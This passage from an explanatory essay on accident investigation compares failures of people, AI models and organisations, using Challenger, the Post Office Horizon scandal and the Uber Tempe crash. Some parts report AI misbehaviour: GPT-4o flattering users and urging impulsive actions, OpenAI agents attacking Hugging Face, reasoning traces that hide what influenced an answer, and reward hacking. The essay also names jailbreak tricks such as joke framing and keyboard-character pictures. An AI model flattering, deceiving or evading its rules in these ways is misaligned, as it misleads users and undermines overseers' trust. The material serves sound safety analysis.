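Thiokol's engineers had already singled out temperature as the variable that mattered that evening, without the benefit of hindsight. Adding the undamaged flights to the plot would not have required knowing the outcome either, and it would have given Boisjoly some of the numbers Marshall was asking him for.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Some accidents might happen even if every warning reached the right person. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly they are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when one step quickly leads to the next, with little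 room to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff can fix a confused timetable later, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a panel light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators concluded from another reading that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow thought that small failures in such systems would sometimes combine in ways that nobody could work out in time. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact.

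Perrow also thought these systems need two conflicting kinds of management. Staff on the spot need freedom to investigate complex interactions, but tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses. He doubted that one organisation could provide both.

*Challenger* fits this theory poorly. Engineers had worried for years about the part that failed, it failed roughly as they had described, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day.

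A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied to Perrow by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which did dangerous work with few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes how authority on a carrier follows rank in quiet periods but shifts to whoever has the relevant expertise when work intensifies. Even junior crew can halt flight operations if they see a danger. Such organisations also train constantly and encourage people to report their own mistakes. Vaughan's later book (2024) treats air traffic control as her "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right.

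Either theory is hard to refute with a single case. A supporter of Perrow can attribute a long safe record to luck, and can classify an awkward accident as an ordinary component failure. A supporter of the Berkeley group can say that an organisation that had an accident was never highly reliable, or had stopped being so. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined near misses with American nuclear weapons and concluded that they supported Perrow. But none of them caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so an opponent could count the same history as a success.

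Safe records are also less informative than they appear. If ten plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, there is about a 74% chance that all ten will run for thirty years without a disaster.

Researchers could test both theories fairly by rating many organisations for complexity, coupling and safety practices before looking at their accident records. If Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled systems should have more accidents even where practices are equally good. If the Berkeley group is right, good practices should greatly reduce accidents among systems that are equally complex and tightly coupled. Both could be partly right. A single case can still refute a narrower claim, and the carriers are good evidence against the idea that an organisation cannot combine central and local control. Vaughan's explanation of *Challenger* would also be wrong if the records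 showed that the accepted level of damage had stayed the same while managers kept exceeding it.

### The GPT-4o update

A more recent case involved favourable measurements and a vague objection. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The update made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

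OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a proxy that can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release evaluation for it. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' concerns but decided to release it because users had responded well.

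The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it was not an independent measure of helpfulness. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and such ratings had also helped to train the update. The testers' unease was imprecise, but it did not depend on whether users felt pleased.

A week later, knowing the outcome, OpenAI publicly described the release as "the wrong call". To decide whether the choice was unreasonable at the time, an investigator would need to know how often testers had said the same about earlier updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch the previous May. The testers' concern deserved much more weight if they had felt uneasy only about this update than if they had felt uneasy about all of them. OpenAI's account does not include this history.

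The weakness was that a tester's opinion about the model's personality could not block a release, although certain safety tests could. This is not a clear example of normalisation of deviance, because the account shows no sign of a limit that rose over several releases. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over concerns about personality, even when A/B tests look good. However, it missed other warnings before its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

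### Finding the failure in the records

An investigator can trace each warning by comparing what its author wrote with what each recipient read and did. In 1978 and 1979, Marshall's engineers sent their superior two memos objecting to the design of the booster joints. The Commission found no reply, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Those memos never left Marshall. The August 1985 briefing did reach headquarters, but the shuttle kept flying. A new reporting channel might have helped with the memos, but not with the briefing, because senior officials had already received that warning.

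Oversight can break down when practice differs from written procedure. NASA's tracking system was supposed to close a problem only after staff had fixed it and verified the repair. In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, testified that he did so because he was asked to. Staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed five days before the Challenger launch, so the launch constraint did not come up in the final review. Mulloy later called the closure an error. Someone who knew only the written procedure would conclude from the entry that Thiokol had repaired the joint.

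Near misses are most useful when tracked over time. At the storage site, an investigator would plot the monthly share of real high-level alarms that the software tagged as faults, including months when nothing went wrong. Marking the date of each rule change on the same graph would show whether the site relaxed a limit after evidence that this was safe or merely after a quiet month. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, which reviewed NASA's methods after the *Challenger* accident, used the O-ring records from before the accident as an example of this kind of analysis.

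The investigator also needs to know who could have stopped the work, how often they had done so, and what happened to them afterwards. Robert Ebeling, who managed the booster's ignition system at Thiokol, believed by December 1985 that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He told others on the team working on the problem, but testified that he had not told "the right people". A written right to halt deliveries at the storage site is weak evidence that an operator would have felt able to halt one if nobody has done so in five years.

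HFACS, AcciMap and CAST are different ways to organise such records after an accident, but an organisation can also test its oversight before one happens. The storage site's owners could have an operator file a realistic but invented report of a wrong tag, then see which version reaches the site manager and how long it takes. They would tell one senior person in advance so that nobody acts on the report dangerously.

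## How do the errors of people, machines and organisations differ in pattern?

After the spill, the storage site's manager might add a second operator, a second copy of the tagging software or a second signatory for changes to the alarm rules. Each addition helps only if it does not make the same errors as the person or system it checks. The manager therefore needs to know the pattern of each decision-maker's errors.

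### Are AI errors stranger than human ones?

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, January 2025) that AI errors stand out more for their weirdness than for their frequency or severity. People usually err at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Schneier and Sanders think language models err at seemingly random times and more evenly across topics. A model might be as likely to produce a wrong calculus answer as a statement that cabbages eat goats, and both would sound equally confident.

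If AI makes errors at unpredictable times, many existing safeguards will work badly on it, because they depend on knowing when errors are likely. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, because people make mistakes if they do one task for too long.

Schneier and Sanders concede that some model errors resemble human ones. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes people's answers to opinion polls. Models tend to guess familiar places such as "America", much as people judge by whatever comes to mind first. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. People can get a model to break its rules by claiming that a request is only a joke, which might also work on a person. Spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters has also worked on models, though it would not fool a person.

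Newer evidence supports the resemblance. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday problems with a choice of two endings. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Nearly all the people and models chose "warmer", but when the soup was on the table instead, both often failed to choose "colder". Overall, people were right 71% of the time. The model that best matched them, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time and struggled with the same categories of problem (a correlation of 0.89). Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

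The stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, but their answers matched people's less well than those of weaker models. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) describes a similar "sweet spot" in reading comprehension, where models made human-like errors only if they were neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak model fails the easy sentences as well as the hard ones, while a very strong model usually gets both right.

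Two decision-makers can also make the same kind of error on different tasks. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects the grids in each pair, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle correctly. The researchers kept the edited programs that reproduced that answer exactly, and could explain about half of the wrong answers this way.

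In one puzzle, the rule was to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Relying on the wrong feature was the most common type of error among people and all the models tested. Both also tended to settle on rules simpler than the correct one.

However, people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. Three of the four "models" were the same one with different amounts of reasoning, which probably explains the higher figures. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example from Japanese quizzes in which 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" but the model answered "torch".

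The same puzzles are hard for different models, so Schneier and Sanders seem to be wrong that AI errors are spread almost evenly. But they are right that human experience is a poor guide to where a model will fail, so developers can find those failures by testing the model but not by judging whether a task looks easy.

### Bias and noise

Bias is error in a consistent direction, and noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. A standard identity shows how they add up:

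mean squared error = bias² + variance

Each judgement's error is the gap between the average judgement and the truth, plus the gap between that judgement and the average. Squaring this sum gives the square of each gap plus twice their product. The product term disappears when we average over all the judgements, because the gaps from the average add up to zero.

Suppose a tank will overflow in 40 minutes, and operators at two sites, North and South, estimate how long they have. The estimates average 50 minutes at North, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and 45 minutes at South, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

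| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 100 | 25 |
| Variance | 25 | 100 |
| Mean squared error | 125 | 125 |
| Error after averaging four independent estimates | 106 | 50 |
| Error after subtracting ten minutes from every estimate | 25 | 125 |

The sites have the same total error but need different remedies. Averaging reduces only the variance, so it helps South much more. Subtracting ten minutes removes North's bias, but at South it turns a five-minute overestimate into a five-minute underestimate.

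An organisation can measure noise with a noise audit, in which many people judge the same case separately. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Daniel Kahneman recalls arranging one at a large insurance company, where underwriters put dollar values on the same realistic cases. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. If these percentages are shares of each pair's average, a 55% gap could mean quotes of about $8,000 and $14,000 for the same policy.

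Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Noise* (2021), also asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they would expect between experts. The median answer was 10%. The insurance figures come from one company and may not apply to others, but in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony reports a similar gap of 44% between analysts at an investment firm.

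A noise audit can be done without knowing the right answer, which makes it easy to run but also means it cannot detect bias. If every underwriter charged half of what a policy should cost, the audit would not detect the error.

Sibony says that algorithms eliminate noise, because a machine gives the same judgement until someone changes it. That is true of a fixed formula, but not of a language model, whose answers can vary from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error comes from this kind of variation. They collected at least 30 answers from a model to each question and calculated what they call error-incoherence:

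error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of bias and variance designed for probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence. Length may still not be the cause, because a model whose reasoning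 has gone wrong might both reason for longer and give less consistent answers.

The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, objects that incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments. When the researchers tested the Gemma 3 family on general knowledge, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. The critic also objects to the measure itself. If a model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, and its successor has a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.003, error-incoherence rises from 10% to 75%, although the successor's answers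 vary less. A reply, apparently from the researchers, accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results mean for AI safety. These objections do not affect the finding about reasoning length.

The results also cannot show how often models pursue the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks did not involve badly specified training goals. In tasks that did, reward hacking would add to bias. A programming solution that fooled the tests would not count as an error.

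The paper includes a survey that Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of its authors, first published on his blog. The survey is one of the few attempts to compare people, organisations and machines directly. He asked acquaintances, all with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning, to rank 60 machine-learning models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, or how consistently each pursues a single set of goals. Creatures, organisations and machines that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

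The survey recorded the opinions of 11 people, and nobody measured how any of the 60 behaved. The raters also disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests that a clever creature may look incoherent only because observers do not understand what it is trying to do. An investigator cannot use the survey to determine whether an organisation's errors are noisier than a machine's.

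### When checkers share their errors

One advantage of noise is that independent errors rarely coincide. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults independently, all three together miss only 0.1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), whereas three identical checkers all miss the same 10%.

Most real checkers fall between these extremes. Suppose a fifth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a dirty camera lens. All three then miss 2% of faults for that reason. Each checker has about an 8.2% chance (8 ÷ 98) of missing any other fault, so all three miss another 0.05% or so by coincidence. The total is about 2%, or twenty times the rate for independent checkers. Adding more checkers hardly helps, because even a hundred of them would all miss the same 2%.

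Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly, in slightly different ways, and combining its answers. This reduces noise. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, but bias did not change. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong in 20% of runs, a majority vote of three runs is wrong about 10% of the time. But if it is wrong in 90% of runs, the majority is wrong 97% of the time. Voting makes a consistent error more frequent, and the unanimous answers may make people more confident in it.

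Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Part of the data came from Helm, a public leaderboard on which 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

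Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, where accurate models would give the same right answer and the leaderboard would mark them all wrong. Some wrong options may also be plausible enough to mislead many models. When one model checks another, errors they share for this reason are as harmful as errors they share because of their training.

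The 60% figure covers only cases where two models are both wrong. It doesn't measure how often that happens, so it can't be used directly in the calculation for the three checkers. It is more directly relevant when one model marks another's work, because the marker will accept any wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as markers overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company.

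They also simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got none (0.75 to the power of 20). Some of that gap is appropriate, since a badly qualified applicant should fail everywhere. But an applicant whom the models all underrate is unlikely to get an interview anywhere.

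People's errors can also be correlated, for example if they had the same training or heard each other's opinions. Sibony describes a meeting in which the boss gives a forecast first and everyone else gradually moves towards it. The forecasts then look less noisy but may be no more accurate, and averaging them mostly counts the boss's opinion several times. Sibony and Kahneman recommend that people write down their judgements separately before any discussion. Departments' errors can be correlated too, since two departments that rely on the same summary will both miss whatever it leaves out.

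A software error can also affect more sites than one person's error, because many sites can run the same software. A tired operator can miss alarms at one site, but a flaw in tagging software can hide the same kind of alarm at every site that uses it. Every site's records will then seem to confirm that such alarms are harmless.

### Repeating a decision

Investigators need to see a single decision-maker make the same decision more than once to separate bias from noise. They can do this with a language model by rerunning it from a saved state, unless the model acted on the outside world, since nobody can undo an email or a payment.

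Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same errors again, so they had probably not been guessing. But people who remember a question may just repeat their earlier answer, which would make their errors look more consistent than they are. Kahneman says people often give different answers when they do not recognise a problem they have already seen. An investigator can therefore disguise a repeated question, for example by changing the tank number and the time of the alarm.

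Nobody can rerun an organisation's decision, because by the time an inquiry starts, staff have left, managers have changed the rules, and everyone knows the outcome. A noise audit, in which several people judge the same case separately, is a partial substitute, but they work without the deadline or their boss present. An exercise in which several teams each meet to decide the same case would come closer to a rerun, though only a large organisation could find enough teams.

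### How far to trust an explanation

Asking people why they made a decision is easy, but their answers can be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory about what causes such choices, much as an onlooker would.

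They accepted that people know other private facts, such as what they were paying attention to. The storage-site operator can therefore report what he was looking at when the alarm appeared more reliably than why he dismissed it, although forgetting and hindsight can distort both answers. A confident explanation is weak evidence of sound reasoning, since some of Studdiford and Lupyan's participants justified wrong answers.

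A model's reasoning trace has one advantage over a later explanation, which is that the model writes it before the answer, so it can affect the answer. But researchers have found that traces are often incomplete. For example, a hint in the prompt may change a model's answer while the trace gives other reasons without mentioning the hint. Asking for an explanation after the answer is riskier still, because models can invent explanations that sound plausible, as Schneier and Sanders warn.

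Investigators can test a model's reasoning trace by deleting or altering a step and letting the model continue, which they cannot do with a person's memory. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that step, although it may have reached the same answer in another way.

An organisation explains its decisions in official minutes, which are good evidence of who attended a meeting, what they decided and when, because people write them before they know the outcome. Minutes are poor evidence of doubt, because if everyone has moved towards the boss's view by the time someone summarises the discussion, they can accurately record a unanimous decision and leave out the objections. Marshall's director received a similar summary before the *Challenger* launch. Drafts, emails and personal notes from the same day are more likely to show who disagreed, and an investigator should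 collect them before interviewing anyone.

| | People | AI models | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where errors cluster | Long watches, rare targets and the limits of their knowledge | Tasks that other models also find hard, which may look easy to people | Handovers between departments and levels of management |
| Bias and noise | Both; experts vary much more than executives expect | Both; noise makes up more of the error when models reason for longer | Both; meetings can hide noise |
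| Correlation between errors | Higher after shared training or discussion | Copies share all their biases; different models share many errors | High when departments rely on the same reports |
| Can the decision be rerun? | Roughly, if the person does not recognise the case | Often, if someone saved the starting state | No, though exercises can imitate it |
| How far to trust explanations | More on what they noticed than on why they acted | As a source of ideas to test | More on dates and decisions than on dissent |

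## What happens when a failure is blamed on the wrong decision-maker?

If the storage site dismisses its night operator and keeps the tagging software, the next operator will see the same wrong tags. Blaming the wrong decision-maker is unfair to whoever takes the blame and leaves the real cause in place. The British Post Office made this mistake for more than a decade.

### Theft or a software error?

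From 1999, Post Office branches kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office expected them to cover any missing money. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office often concluded that the subpostmaster had stolen the difference. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison, and some took their own lives. In December 2019, the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon had caused many shortfalls in branch accounts.

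A shortfall alone cannot distinguish theft from a software error, because both predict it. Other evidence could have done so:

| Evidence | If the subpostmaster stole | If the software was wrong | Who had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal bank records | Often unexplained money | Nothing unusual | The subpostmaster |
| Full log of the branch's transactions | Entries match what staff typed | Some entries that nobody at the branch typed | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request |
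| List of known software faults | No fault fits the shortfall | A fault may fit its date and amount | Fujitsu |
| Shortfalls at other branches | No link to the software | Clusters after the same update or fault | The Post Office and Fujitsu |
| Accounts under a temporary replacement | Shortfalls stop | Shortfalls may continue | The Post Office |

The accuser or its supplier held most of this evidence. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for IT, told the government that defendants had struggled to obtain system logs and error reports. Many subpostmasters also recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had such problems, so they did not know that other branches had similar problems they could compare with their own.

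Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed accounts that they knew did not match the cash in the branch. Such a plea was weak evidence of theft, because an innocent person who faced prison and could not obtain the logs also had a strong reason to plead guilty. Yet people could mistake each conviction for further evidence that Horizon worked.

Blaming only the software would be another misattribution, because the organisation also failed to act on warnings. Horizon produced the wrong totals, but people at the Post Office chose to prosecute. The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, found that some senior and less senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. Yet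 the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon had caused the shortfalls, as Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports.

### Why did courts presume that the computer worked?

Under a 1984 law, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, considered this an unnecessary burden. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) explains.

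In principle, a defendant can overcome this presumption fairly easily. According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the side relying on it must then prove that it was. But subpostmasters needed the logs to raise that doubt, and a request for them could look like guesswork unless the subpostmaster could already point to a specific fault.

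Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were incorrect. Statistically, software can also be right about nearly every branch and still be wrong about many of the people it implicates. Suppose there are 12,000 branches. Each year, the software wrongly shows a large shortfall at one branch in 1,000, and one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals a similar amount. Twelve of the 24 people with shortfalls are innocent, although the software was right about 99.9% of branches. Suppose investigators would find nothing unusual in the bank records of 30% of thieves and 95% of innocent people. If they find nothing unusual in a suspect's records, the odds are about three to one that the software was wrong.

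In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which asked for views on changing the rule. The ministry wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. That distinction may be hard to apply to a system like Horizon, which recorded what staff typed and also calculated how much cash a branch should hold. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the government had apparently not published a response by September 2026.

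Restoring the 1984 rule might not help much. In a submission, the research project Probable Futures calls both the old requirement and the current presumption outdated, partly because many newer systems produce probabilistic results. A supplier might also have met the old requirement with a routine assurance that its computer was working. A defendant needs access to the fault records and enough money to pay an expert to read them.

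The inquiry has not finished assigning responsibility. Williams (2026), its chair, announced in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining five volumes would appear together and were still "some months away". He must send a written warning to anyone he is likely to criticise and consider their reply, which delays the report but gives people a chance to show that he is blaming the wrong person. Police are waiting for the report before recommending any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*. Meanwhile, the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

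### The last six seconds in Tempe

Investigators of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, had the detailed records that the subpostmasters lacked. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo running driving software developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the software.

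The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
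| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown"; never predicts that she will enter the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as unknown and partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
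| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle directly ahead; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The dashboard video made the road look darker than it was. Someone who saw only the video, in which the pedestrian becomes visible just two seconds before impact, might have blamed her or the darkness. She was also crossing away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgement. Police later drove the car along the road at the same time of night and could see an officer in similar clothes from 637 feet away. That estimate is generous because they were driving at 5 mph and knew where to look, but the operator still had a clear view of the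 pedestrian from about 350 feet.

An attentive operator could probably have stopped the car in time. It was travelling at about 45 mph, and police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. With a 1.5-second reaction time, it would have needed about 170 feet to stop, so the operator had to start reacting by about 2.7 seconds before impact. But she was looking down from 6 seconds until 1 second before impact. She had spent 34% of her time in the moving car looking towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction near the time of the crash.

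The NTSB attributed the safety driver's distraction to automation complacency. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, which suggests that she was relying heavily on the software. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. But complacency may not fully explain why she had the phone within reach, because she put it there before the drive began. Investigators could test this by comparing how often she looked at the phone when she was driving and when the software was. If she looked about as often in both cases, the main problem would be a phone habit, but if she looked only when the software was driving, complacency would be a better explanation.

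The software's errors had a different cause. Each time it changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no apparent direction. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

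Uber had also built in the one-second braking delay, to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. If the software could not avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it would only slow the car gradually and alert the operator. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit the pedestrian at under 20 mph if it had braked at 0.71 g, the software's maximum, as soon as the software detected the emergency. This estimate ignores the time brakes take to act and the software's limit on how suddenly it could apply them. Neither design choice was reward hacking, because the software followed its designers' rules rather than exploiting a measured target.

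Uber's oversight was weak. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could check recordings of operators but rarely did unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use. The stated penalty was dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash.

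Uber's software also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, varying the pedestrian's movement in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. Both companies had an interest in a favourable result, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Still, Uber and Volvo solved the interference problem after the crash, so Volvo's braking system could have been available.

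### Who took the blame?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

This ranking is partly a matter of judgement. An attentive operator, active Volvo brakes or software that expected people to cross anywhere would each probably have prevented the death. Removing one factor at a time can show that each mattered, but not which mattered most.

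The criminal outcomes were narrower than the NTSB's findings. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, a county prosecutor said there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

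*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who had limited control over an automated system can be blamed for what it did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human. An Observer column on Memex applies the idea to the Tempe operator, the Three Mile Island operators and the pilots of an Air France plane.

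The subpostmasters fit this description better than the Tempe operator does. They had no control over Horizon's errors, while she had a brake pedal and enough time to use it. Her conviction may have been fair, but it is a poor guide to preventing another crash, because replacing her would not have changed the software or turned on Volvo's brakes. Before Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in each car, added a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, kept Volvo's brakes active and removed the one-second delay.

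### Would someone else have done the same?

The substitution test is a way to judge whether a person deserves blame. Neil Johnston, a specialist in aviation safety, proposed it in the 1990s, and Reason later popularised it. An investigator imagines a substitute with the same training and experience, in the same situation and with the same information. If the substitute would probably have done the same, punishing the original person is unlikely to prevent a recurrence.

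The Post Office could have carried out this test literally, by having an experienced relief worker run a branch on the same software. Continued shortfalls would have been strong evidence against theft. If the shortfalls had stopped, that would have been weaker evidence for theft, because an intermittent fault might not have recurred.

Whether other competent people would have done what the Tempe operator did depends on how one describes her actions. Many might look away for five seconds after months of supervising a car that rarely needs help, but fewer would stream a television show for a whole trip. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, so she was not the only one, but it is unclear how common this was because Uber did not count its checks and mostly checked people after a report. Investigators could get a better answer by randomly sampling recordings of many operators and measuring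 how long each looked away.

Asking colleagues what they would have done is easier but less reliable. They may overestimate how carefully they would have behaved, especially if hindsight bias makes the danger seem obvious.

Even an accurate answer does not show that the behaviour was acceptable. If every operator watches television, they would all pass the test, although the road would be no safer. Similarly, another manager at NASA might well have accepted the same O-ring damage before the *Challenger* launch. Failing the test also does not show that the person was the only cause. Even if every other Tempe operator would have watched the road, Uber was still relying on one person, with Volvo's emergency brakes switched off.

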